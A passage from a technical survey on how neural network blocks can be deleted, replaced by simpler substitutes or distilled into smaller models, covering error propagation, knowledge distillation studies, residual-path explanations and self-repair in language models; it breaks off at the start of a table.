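e_n ≤ ε (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = ε (γⁿ − 1) / (γ − 1)

If each of 12 blocks introduces an error of ε and has a gain of 1.1, the total error is at most (3.138 − 1)/0.1 × ε, or 21.4ε. With a gain of 1, the bound is 12ε. With a gain of 0.9, earlier errors shrink as they pass through later blocks, and the bound is 7.2ε.

The worst case requires all the errors to point in the same direction. If they stayed at right angles to one another, the total would be only √12 (about 3.5) times one block's error with a gain of 1, and about 6.5 times with a gain of 1.1.

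Training the substitutes together can reduce the total loss of accuracy, because later ones can learn to correct earlier errors. In Ren and colleagues' largest model, the losses from replacing the four groups of layers separately with LSTMs add up to 28.6 points, but replacing all of them together lowered accuracy by only 8.0 points, less than the 8.4 lost by replacing just the first three layers. With Mamba, the separate losses add up to 1.9 points, and replacing all four groups together lowered accuracy by 2.1.

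Puzzle, a method from NVIDIA, relies on the damage from replacing several blocks being roughly the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone. It first builds a library of substitutes for every block of a large language model, training them on the block's own inputs and outputs. The options include attention with fewer keys and values, narrower MLPs, single linear layers and removing the block entirely. Each substitute is put alone into the intact model to measure the damage it causes. An optimisation program then chooses one option per block to minimise the total measured damage within set limits on memory and speed. Finally, the assembled model is trained to match the original's probabilities, which can repair errors that the sum did not capture.

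NVIDIA used Puzzle to turn Llama 3.1 70B into Nemotron-51B, a publicly released model with 51 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA, the smaller model processes about 2.2 times as much text in the same time and keeps 98.4 percent of the original's benchmark accuracy.

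## Distilling a whole network into a simpler model

Researchers can also leave the original network unchanged and train a separate, simpler model to reproduce its outputs. The original is called the teacher and the new model the student. The two need not share any parts, so the student can be a shallow network or even a decision tree. Training usually compares only their outputs, so the student can match the teacher while computing them in a completely different way.

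### Soft labels and temperature

A "hard" label names the correct class without distinguishing among the others. A trained classifier gives every class a probability, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained student models on these "soft" labels. Soft labels carry extra information because they show which mistakes are more likely. For example, a classifier may occasionally mistake a car for a garbage truck, but will hardly ever mistake it for a carrot.

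The probabilities come from the logits, one number zᵢ for each class, through a softmax with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. Suppose that a picture of a dog has the logits 30, 20 and 10 for the classes dog, cat and truck. The numbers come from an example by Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*

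| | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| Soft label, T = 10 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Only the soft labels show that this dog, with logits of 30 for dog, 20 for cat and 10 for truck, looks more like a cat than like a truck. A second dog with the cat and truck logits swapped would have the same hard label but different soft labels. If a student gave the first dog the second dog's probabilities, the KL divergence would be 0.15 at T = 10 but only 0.0005 at T = 1, which is too small to influence training much.

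Hinton and colleagues use the same temperature for both models during training and set the student's back to 1 afterwards. If they know the correct labels, they add a second loss term for those, with a lower weight. They also multiply the imitation term by T², for a reason that follows from its gradient. If vᵢ are the teacher's logits, pᵢ its probabilities and qᵢ the student's, the gradient with respect to the student's logit zᵢ is

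(qᵢ − pᵢ) / T

At a high temperature, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. If the logits of each model average zero over the N classes, the gradient is then approximately

(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

This is the gradient of a squared error between the two sets of logits, divided by NT². Multiplying by T² therefore keeps the balance between the two loss terms roughly constant when T changes.

Ba and Caruana train students on the teacher's logits instead of its softmax probabilities. They point out that the softmax discards information, since the logits 30, 20 and 10 give the same probabilities as 10, 0 and −10. This is true at every temperature, so even a student that matches all the teacher's probabilities may have different logits.

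Training on a large network's soft labels can make a small network much more accurate. Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors on the handwritten digits of MNIST. A smaller one made 146 errors when it learned from hard labels and 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft labels at T = 20. Part of this gain may come from the soft labels reducing overfitting, because the small network was otherwise trained without regularisation.

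In another test, the student's training images included no 3s. The student then missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned that the class was very rare. Raising a single number, the student's built-in bias towards answering 3, reduced the misses to 14. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to that class on pictures of other digits.

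### Whether students need depth and convolution

Ba and Caruana used distillation to test whether deep networks need their depth. They trained networks to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, in TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. The teacher was an ensemble that averaged the outputs of nine convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of the input. Each student had a single hidden layer and no convolution.

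| Network | Parameters | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, hard labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers, hard labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Convolution and three hidden layers, hard labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine convolutional networks (teacher) | 125 million | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer, distilled | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, distilled | 180 million | 20.0% |

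The smaller student slightly outperformed a three-layer network of the same size. Ba and Caruana argue that if a shallow network can closely mimic a deep one with the same number of parameters, the deep network's function didn't really have to be deep. These results don't quite meet that condition, because the student learned from the ensemble, and its error rate was still 3.1 points higher than the ensemble's. The three-layer network wasn't its teacher, and their similar error rates don't show that the student mimicked it closely. The experiment does show that a network with one hidden layer can reach an accuracy that it failed to reach when trained on hard labels, so part of deep networks' advantage was that they were easier to train well.

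Networks without convolution did badly on CIFAR-10's small images at any depth, so Ba and Caruana gave their student network one convolutional layer. The student needed about 70 million parameters and reached 85.8 percent accuracy, compared with 89.0 percent for its teacher.

*Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a better teacher, an ensemble of 16 networks with 93.8 percent accuracy. To guard against poor training, an automatic search chose the learning rate, layer widths and other settings for each kind of student. The table gives accuracy for networks with 10 million parameters.

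| Network | Hard labels | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| No convolution, 1 hidden layer | – | 69.5% |
| No convolution, 2 hidden layers | – | 73.4% |
| No convolution, 5 hidden layers | – | 71.4% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.75% | 92.6% |

Distillation helped every convolutional student, with the largest gains for the shallowest, but it did not make up for missing layers. A student with one convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters scored 87.7 percent, while one with two convolutional layers and only 1 million parameters scored 87.9 percent. Urban and colleagues conclude that networks for this task need both depth and convolution, though they can have fewer layers than the teachers, which had eight convolutional layers each.

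The conclusion depends on the limit on the student's size. A fully connected layer can compute any convolution, but it needs separate weights for every position in the image, so a large enough student without convolution could in principle match the teacher. The two studies also differ in the strength of their evidence, because a successful student proves that its architecture is sufficient, while a failed one might have succeeded with better training. Urban and colleagues' careful search makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

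### Distilling into decision trees

A shallow network is still hard to read. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, chose a student that people can follow one decision at a time. At each branching point, the tree computes the probability of going right:

p = σ(β(w · x + b))

Here x is the input image, w is a filter with one weight per pixel, b is an offset, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharp the decision is. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The tree is "soft" because during training every leaf contributes in proportion to the probability of reaching it. This lets gradient descent adjust all the filters together. To classify an image, Frosst and Hinton use only the most probable leaf.

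They tested the trees on MNIST, on Connect Four positions, where the tree predicts who will win, and on the Letter dataset, which describes capital letters by simple measurements. The trees have a depth of 8, or 9 for the Letter dataset.

| Data | Teacher | Distilled tree | Tree trained on plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Connect Four | Not reported | 80.60% | 78.63% |
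| Letter | 95.9% | 81.0% | 78.0% |

On MNIST, distillation closed about half the gap between the plain tree and the network, though the training targets there combined the network's predictions with the true labels. On the letters, it closed only a sixth of the gap. The network classified 95.9 percent of the letters correctly and the distilled tree 81.0 percent, so the two must have given different answers on at least 14.9 percent.

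The explanation of any one decision is the list of filters along its path. For a digit, that means eight filters of 784 weights each, which a reader can view as small pictures. In the Connect Four tree, the first filter separates games with pieces near the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre. Frosst and Hinton treat this split as a fact about the game, and they may well be right. They do not claim that the network makes the same split, and they write that the tree works "in a completely different way" from the network. The path therefore fully explains the tree's decision but does not explain the network's, even when both give the same answer.

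Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2018), in *YASENN*, tried to stay closer to the teacher by fitting one small tree to each layer. The trees form a boosted ensemble, in which each tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. If a_ℓ(x) is the activation of layer ℓ, T_ℓ its tree and ȳ the network's average logits, then tree ℓ learns to predict

NN(x) − ȳ − Σ_{k<ℓ} T_k(a_k(x))

from a_ℓ(x), where NN(x) stands for the network's logits. An input ends up in one leaf of each tree, and the list of leaves serves as a short code for its route through the network.

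For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, three trees with two, two and four leaves gave 16 codes. Zharov and colleagues examined two codes for which the trees predicted a positive review with near certainty. They fitted a logistic regression to the words to see how the reviews differed. The first code covered reviews with words of praise, and the second covered reviews that merely lacked words of criticism. They suggest trusting the network less in the second case. The trees and the network chose the same class for 100 percent of the training reviews with the first code and 94 percent of those with the second.

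This reveals more about the network than fitting a tree to its outputs alone, because the codes depend on the network's activations. But the trees predict the final logits rather than the next layer's input, so they don't reproduce any layer's computation. Like a tree that replaces only the final layer, they also need activations from running the network first. Zharov and colleagues don't report how closely the trees match the network overall. In a small test with two inputs, the trees were least accurate where data was sparse, and explanations based on them could be wrong there.

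### One small layer in place of a speech model's whole stack

In addition to the deletion experiments on speech models described earlier, Dorszewski and colleagues replaced all 12 or 24 transformer layers at once. They kept each model's feature extractor, which turns sound into vectors, and put one or two small "mimicking" layers between it and the final classifier. A mimicking layer was either a transformer layer or a simpler one that maps each vector to z numbers and back to its original length. They call the simpler kind "linear" but describe the result as replacing the stack with a single non-linear layer.

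Training had two phases. In the first, the new layers trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, to reproduce the original stack's output vectors, with squared error as the loss. When there were two new layers, the first learned to reproduce the output of the early group of similar layers that the team had found. In the second phase, the new layers and the classifier trained for another 30 epochs on the correct labels. As a control, the team trained single layers from random weights on the labels alone.

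The table shows the results for one layer of the simpler kind with z = 768. The new layers' scores have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

| Model | Parameters | Original accuracy | Imitation, then labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 base | 94.6 → 6.0 million | 97.6% | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| wav2vec2 large | 315.7 → 6.6 million | 97.1% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| wavLM base | 94.6 → 6.0 million | 97.2% | 93.8% | 92.1% |
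| wavLM large | 315.7 → 6.6 million | 98.9% | 90.6% | 89.3% |

Dorszewski and colleagues report that the replacement removes 95 to 98 percent of the parameters and up to 94 percent of the running time, and that most of the altered models keep more than 95 percent of the original accuracy. However, the layers that give the largest savings don't give the best accuracy. In the base version of wav2vec2, only the narrowest layers (z = 32) remove 95 percent of the parameters, and the best of those keeps just under 95 percent of the original accuracy. The large wavLM model's best result, with two mimicking layers, was 93.0 percent accuracy, which is 94 percent of the original.

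In the wav2vec2 models, a control layer that was never trained on the stack's output did almost as well as one trained for 50 epochs to imitate it. In the wavLM models, imitation added between one and two points, so it may have helped a little. Using two mimicking layers instead of one made no significant difference. The good scores therefore don't show that a small layer learned the stack's computation, because the task evidently doesn't require it.

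When the team removed the stack and trained only a linear classifier on the extractor's vectors, accuracy was still 79 percent, compared with about 3 percent for guessing among the 35 words. Much of the information needed to tell the words apart is therefore available before the first transformer layer, and one non-linear layer extracts most of the rest. Because each recording lasts one second and contains a single word, this test would reveal little of the benefit of a stack that represents accents, grammar and long sentences.

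Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that the stack is almost completely redundant for downstream applications, the specific tasks for which engineers adapt a general speech model. Their evidence covers only one such task, so the stack may do nothing useful or, as with the deletions, the task may be too easy to need it. Full transcription would be a better test, especially if a layer trained by imitation succeeded and one trained only on labels failed. The stack may also have been useful during general training. Dorszewski and colleagues mention a model of brain recordings whose transformer layers helped at that stage but were unnecessary, or even harmful, for the final tasks.

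### Accuracy without agreement

The scores so far in this section, apart from those for the two groups of film reviews, compare a student with the correct answers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) compares students with their teachers, using KL divergence and fidelity, also called top-1 agreement.

In an easy case, the student did copy the teacher. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small image network trained on only 200 MNIST digits, so it made many errors. When trained on enough images labelled by the teacher, a student with the same architecture agreed with it on more than 99 percent of the test digits.

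The result was very different for ResNet-56, a 56-layer residual network, on CIFAR-100 images. The student again had the teacher's architecture, so it could have matched the teacher perfectly. Yet their agreement on test images stayed below 80 percent, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training data. With little extra data, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As more data raised their agreement, the student's accuracy fell.

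When the teacher was an ensemble, and therefore more accurate than any single student, closer agreement tended to raise accuracy. Stanton and colleagues found an exception when they trained ensembles on half of the CIFAR-100 training images, then distilled some students on the same half and others on the other half. Students that reused the teacher's images were more accurate but agreed with it less. In all the tests with a five-network teacher, the highest agreement was about 86 percent.

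Some of that agreement would occur without imitation. If one model is right on 95 percent of inputs and another on 75 percent, they must agree on at least 70 percent, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained more students in the same way from an independent teacher and measured how often they agreed with the original teacher. These students often agreed with it nearly as much as the students trained to copy it.

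The students failed partly because training from random weights did not find a good copy of the teacher, even when one existed. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79 percent of its own training images after 300 epochs, and on 83 percent after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended in a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25 percent of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100 percent when they made up 37.5 percent.

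In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of the student's training data. They compared distillation to training on hard labels and to training with label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others. Smoothed labels are soft but contain nothing the teacher learned. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for students with the teacher's architecture.

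| Share of the teacher's training data | Hard labels | Change with label smoothing | Change with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Softening the labels hardly helped by itself, so the students gained from information in the teacher's probabilities. Students that gained more accuracy also tended to agree more with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100 percent. A teacher with ten times as much data makes far fewer mistakes than the student would on its own, so copying it usually gives the right answer. This can explain the apparent conflict with Stanton and colleagues' finding for identical networks. Some of the correlation is also automatic, since two accurate models agree more often than an accurate and an inaccurate one.

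The benefit disappears as the student gets more data or more parameters than the teacher, and eventually hard labels work better. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that the share of data at which this happens is inversely proportional to the student's relative size, but their own figures don't fit such a simple rule. The share is close to 1 for students of the teacher's size, so it should be about 0.013 for a student 77 times as large. On CIFAR-10 it was about 0.7. Distillation doesn't always save computation either. For a small language model, two of the three teachers they tried made training less efficient than ordinary labels did, because running the teacher also takes computation.

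### What agreement shows about the teacher's internals

High agreement is evidence that a network as simple as the student can compute nearly the same function as the teacher on similar inputs, however the teacher computes it. Suppose a student with one hidden layer gives the teacher's answer on all of 1,000 new test inputs drawn at random. If the two disagreed on more than 0.3 percent of such inputs, the chance of this result would be below 5 percent. One hidden layer would therefore probably be enough to reproduce nearly all the teacher's answers on such inputs.

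Distillation provides limited evidence about how the teacher works, because different computations can produce the same function. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Their answers match for every n, so the answers can't reveal which program is running, even though only the first needs more steps as n grows. Similarly, a shallow student can show that a task doesn't require depth, but not that a deep teacher made no use of its depth.

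Training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs can nevertheless make their features more alike, though better imitation doesn't reliably do so. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared features with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high when the same pairs of inputs have similar features in both networks. In image networks, distilled students' features were closer to the teacher's than those of students trained on hard labels, particularly when data were scarce. In language models, distilled students' features were often less like the teacher's, even though distillation improved their predictions when data were scarce.

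Similar features don't guarantee similar answers either. In Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiment, the student's CKA with the teacher was between 0.89 and 0.94 at three depths, where 1 is a perfect match, but the two still disagreed on 23 percent of the test images. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights raised the CKA slightly at each depth but did not improve agreement.

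Researchers who want a student to reflect a teacher's internal steps can use the teacher's activations as well as its outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes an algorithm that uses both to turn networks into decision trees. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which makes it faster than the best known methods for learning such trees from data or from queries to the model. The algorithm treats each path from the tree's root as an intermediate result and looks for it inside the network. It relies on a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store intermediate results as directions in their activations. Checking whether a particular teacher stores a tree's paths this way requires examining its activations, because its outputs could match the tree's either way.

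## Why redundancy makes replacement easier

A substitute can miss most of what a block computes and still leave the network's answers almost unchanged. There are four main reasons why a network may tolerate the loss:

- The block's update is small compared with the residual stream.
- Other blocks already do the same work, and the network needs only one copy of the result.
- Later blocks respond to the missing update in a way that makes up for part of it.
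- The test inputs never need what the block does.

Several of these can apply to the same block, and they support different conclusions. A block that makes only a tiny update may contribute almost nothing. But if later blocks compensate when a block is removed, that block may still be central to how the intact network reaches its answer.

### How an error reaches the output

Let x be the vector that leaves a block in the intact network, and let G(x) be the logits that the later layers compute from it. If the substitute produces x + e instead, where e is its error, then for small errors

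G(x + e) ≈ G(x) + Je

Here J is the Jacobian of all the later layers together. The error in the logits is roughly Je, so its size depends on both the direction and the length of e. Suppose the stream has only two entries, a and b, and a logit's derivative is 10 with respect to a and 0.1 with respect to b. An error of 0.1 in a changes the logit by 1, while an error ten times as large in b changes it by only 0.1.

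FVU depends on the length of e but not on J, which can explain why Whipp's linear map for the first MLP of llama-160m did so much damage despite its low FVU.

The effect on the predicted probabilities follows from the same expansion. If the logits change by small amounts δᵢ, and δ̄ is their average weighted by the original probabilities pᵢ, then

KL ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)²

Halving a small error therefore reduces the KL divergence to about a quarter, and an error that raises every logit equally costs nothing.

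Deleting a block removes its update f(x), so the error e is −f(x), which is small if the update is small. On easy inputs, either f(x) or its effect Jf(x) is close to zero. J already includes some compensation by later blocks. If the next block's update has Jacobian J₁, the error after that block is e + J₁e, which is zero if J₁e = −e.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found cancellation of this kind in language models. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers wrote partly opposite updates, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took the fifty directions in which a layer's update was strongest and used the next layer's Jacobian to estimate how that next layer responds to a small change along each one. The responses formed two groups, one centred near −1, which cancels the change completely, and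 the other near +0.5, which increases it by half. Where neighbouring layers did not oppose each other, most responses were near zero.

A substitute's error could thus vanish after one layer or grow, depending on its direction. But the fifty directions cover only about 15 percent of the variance of the layer's update, and a substitute's errors may lie mostly in other directions. Patrawala and colleagues also found no such pattern in GPT-2, although Balogh could replace any single MLP of GPT-2 Large with a linear map with little loss in performance. A network can therefore tolerate a substitute's errors even if the next layer doesn't cancel them.

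The expansion can fail when errors are large, and it can miss duplicated work. Suppose an entry s of the stream starts at 0, two blocks each add 1 to it, and a later layer computes the smaller of s and 1. At s = 2 the derivative is zero, so the expansion predicts that deleting one block or both changes nothing. This is correct for one block, but deleting both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

### Residual networks as collections of paths

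An older account of tolerance starts from the residual addition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out the output of a residual network in full. For two blocks it is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

At each block of a residual network, data can pass through f or go around it. Two blocks give four routes from input to output, and n blocks give 2ⁿ. Each block's f lies on half of the routes, so deleting one block leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹. A network without residual additions has only one route, and deleting any layer breaks it.

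Veit and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network, which has 54 blocks, and a 15-layer VGG, an image network without residual additions. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where accuracy fell modestly.

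Next, Veit and colleagues deleted several random blocks at once, and the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. They see this as a sign that the network behaves like an ensemble, which also gets gradually worse as it loses members. Deleting ten blocks left 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or one in 1,024 (they miscalculate this as roughly one in a million), and raised the error to about 20 percent. They describe the loss up to this point as slight, but the error was roughly triple the 6.10 percent of an intact network of this size.

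They also swapped random pairs of blocks, which created paths that the network never used in training. The error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

In the 54-block network, more than 95 percent of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. When Veit and colleagues sent gradients back along single paths, the gradient shrank exponentially with the number of blocks. After accounting for the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 percent of the total. They then trained a network from scratch with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, so that it used mainly short paths. Its error was 5.96 percent, not significantly different from the 6.10 percent of the network trained with all its blocks.

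Short paths are also more likely to survive deletion. If a researcher deletes d of n blocks, the share of paths of length x that remain is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. For n = 54, this gives:

| Blocks on the path | 1 deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 8.8% |
| 11 | 80% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
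| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | Almost none |

Veit and colleagues use this to explain why performance fell severely only after about 20 deletions.

### Does the number of paths explain the tolerance?

The number of paths depends only on the number of blocks, but the damage from a deletion also depends on what the blocks do. Suppose each of n blocks multiplies its input by a and adds the result to that input. Together they multiply the original input by (1 + a)ⁿ, which expands into 2ⁿ terms, one for each path. Deleting a block always removes half of these terms, but the output falls by about 1 percent when a = 0.01 and by 50 percent when a = 1. The two cases differ only in the size of the update each block adds, so that size must account for the difference in damage.

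The count also gives every block the same importance, even though the blocks that reduce the resolution were harder to delete and the first MLP of Pythia-2.8B is much harder to replace than a middle one. Because real blocks are nonlinear, their output is not a sum over paths. The term f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) splits into separate contributions from y₀ and f₁(y₀) only if f₂ is linear.

Small updates explain the swapping experiment equally well. If two neighbouring blocks add linear updates Ax and Bx, swapping them changes the output by (AB − BA)x. If each update is at most a tenth as long as its input, this change is at most 2 percent of the input's length. Explaining the contrast with VGG doesn't require 2ⁿ paths either, since one bypass around each block is enough.

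*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers separate evidence for the ensemble view, using networks with fewer layers in sequence and several residual functions in parallel in each block. A 14-layer version with 1.7 million parameters had an error of 6.42 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61 and 6.37 percent for two 110-layer residual networks of the same size. An 8-layer version had an error of 7.37 percent. The task evidently doesn't need 110 layers in sequence, but this isn't evidence about how a 110-layer network works, just as a shallow student's success isn't evidence about how its teacher works.

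Path counting is therefore a useful description of a residual network's structure, but it does not explain how much a deletion costs.

### Refinement in small steps

Another account, iterative refinement, is that each block slightly improves an estimate carried in the residual stream. If each of ten blocks removes 30 percent of the remaining error, the network ends with 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent, of the initial error. With one block deleted, it ends with 0.7⁹, or 4.0 percent. The blocks after the deleted one receive a larger error, so their corrections are 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as large as before.

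Removing an earlier block should change the updates of later blocks if they correct whatever error remains, but should leave those updates about the same if blocks contribute independently, as in an ensemble.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measures this in Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed the updates made by later layers. As described earlier, layers in the second half were nearly independent of each other, which fits an ensemble better than a chain of corrections.

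The same experiments showed a sharp change near the middle of the network, after which updates were much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers. Updates before the change tended to oppose the stream's current direction, while later ones tended to reinforce it. Skipping a layer in the second half only at earlier positions in the text had almost no effect on later tokens. This suggests that these layers adjust the current prediction and compute little that later positions use.

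Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in the first half of the network undo part of each other's work, which does not fit a simple picture of refinement either. They propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the last part of the number "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this idea directly.

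### Self-repair in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found strong compensation when they removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's most likely next token. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that logit, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt and later layers can change in response.

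For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, although it should be larger if damage spreads through the network. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution, as layer 20 did when layer 18 was missing. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was missing.

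Together, the two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit in the middle layers. At that rate, deleting an attention layer that adds 2 to the logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. The developers had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so dropout can't have caused the effect in this model. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components and so favour networks that still work when components fail.

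Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, made similar measurements for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the original effect, so the model predicted better without the head.

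Part of this repair requires no response from any later block. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, and the smaller factor S′ then enlarges everything that is left. If nothing else changes,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

For a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't restore the head's influence on which token ranks first.

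The choice of replacement affects the rescaling too. Rushing and Nanda examined one attention head in Pythia-160M on the 2 percent of tokens where it mattered most. Zeroing the head's output shrank the scaling factor on all of these tokens, while replacing it with the head's output from other text shrank the factor on 91 percent. A substitute that keeps the residual stream at its normal length should cause less of this apparent repair.

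Some apparent repair may come from computation the network was already doing before the damage. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later MLP always subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x, which looks like 70 percent repair, although the MLP follows the same rule as before. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines this possibility by varying the strength of the intervention. On its scale, 1 leaves a component's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Each standard kind of ablation corresponds to a point on this scale that depends on the data, so two studies may report different amounts of repair because they disturbed the component by different amounts.

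*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of compensation in Pythia-410M. The researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another. As the removals went on, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress tokens the model already favours weakened until their suppression had almost disappeared. The backup heads did not contribute more when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, so the loss probably affects the backup heads through other components in between.

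### Spreading a computation over many layers

A network with more layers than a computation needs may divide each step among several of them. The match by relative depth described earlier is indirect evidence for this. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that match for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

The paper also tests whether harder problems make more use of the late layers. It finds no increase for harder mathematics problems or for questions that need more steps of reasoning, though it uses only 20 examples at each level. This result is compatible with the finding that deleting layers harms mathematics earlier than other tasks, because a model could use the same fixed sequence of layers for every problem and still need nearly all of them to get a mathematics problem right.

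In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied artificial languages for which they knew the best method of prediction. A random grammar generates each sentence from a tree of hidden symbols. The best predictor, belief propagation, combines evidence from the words as it moves up the tree, then passes predictions back down. This takes seven steps for the four-level trees they used.

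Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on these sentences. Linear maps from the transformers' activations recovered the results of the seven steps in roughly the expected order. They then varied the number of layers and compared the vectors for each sentence with those for its translation into a second artificial language. When the network had enough layers for the computation, the similarity always peaked near the middle of the network, and extra layers stretched the pattern.

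If a network spreads seven steps evenly over 28 layers, each layer does about a quarter of a step, so deleting a layer should do less harm than in a seven-layer network. Doshi and colleagues did not test this by deleting layers, and their networks and languages are far simpler than real ones. The idea fits Cannistraci and colleagues' finding that replacing a block harms larger image models less, although larger models differ in width as well as depth.

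### Why early layers are often the exception

Early layers in language models are often harder to replace than middle ones, partly because more layers come after them. If every later block increases the size of an error by 5 percent, an error introduced after the second of 32 blocks grows by a factor of 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3, while one introduced after the 30th grows by a factor of only about 1.1. The residual stream also has a smaller norm near the start, so an update of the same size changes its direction more.

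How easily a layer can be replaced also depends on what it does. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. These layers add little directly to the answer, but later layers depend on their output. If that output is wrong, the layers that might compensate for it receive bad input. Skipping layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B also affected predictions for later tokens, so the damage can spread to other positions through attention.

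*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data, then estimated the prediction after each remaining layer. In many cases performance dropped immediately and recovered over the following layers. However, TabPFN(2.5), one of these models, typically did not recover when its early layers were disturbed.

Blocks can also be hard to replace for reasons other than early position. In DINO image models, late blocks are the hardest to replace with linear maps. In Veit and colleagues' residual networks, the blocks that reduce the resolution are hard to replace wherever they occur. In both language models and TabPFN(2.5), the final layers have a special role in forming the prediction. In each case, the block supplies something that the rest of the network depends on and can't easily get elsewhere.

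### Experiments that separate the four sources

A single deletion or replacement can't show why a network tolerates the change. Additional tests can help to separate the explanations:

| Source of tolerance | Experiment | Result that supports it |
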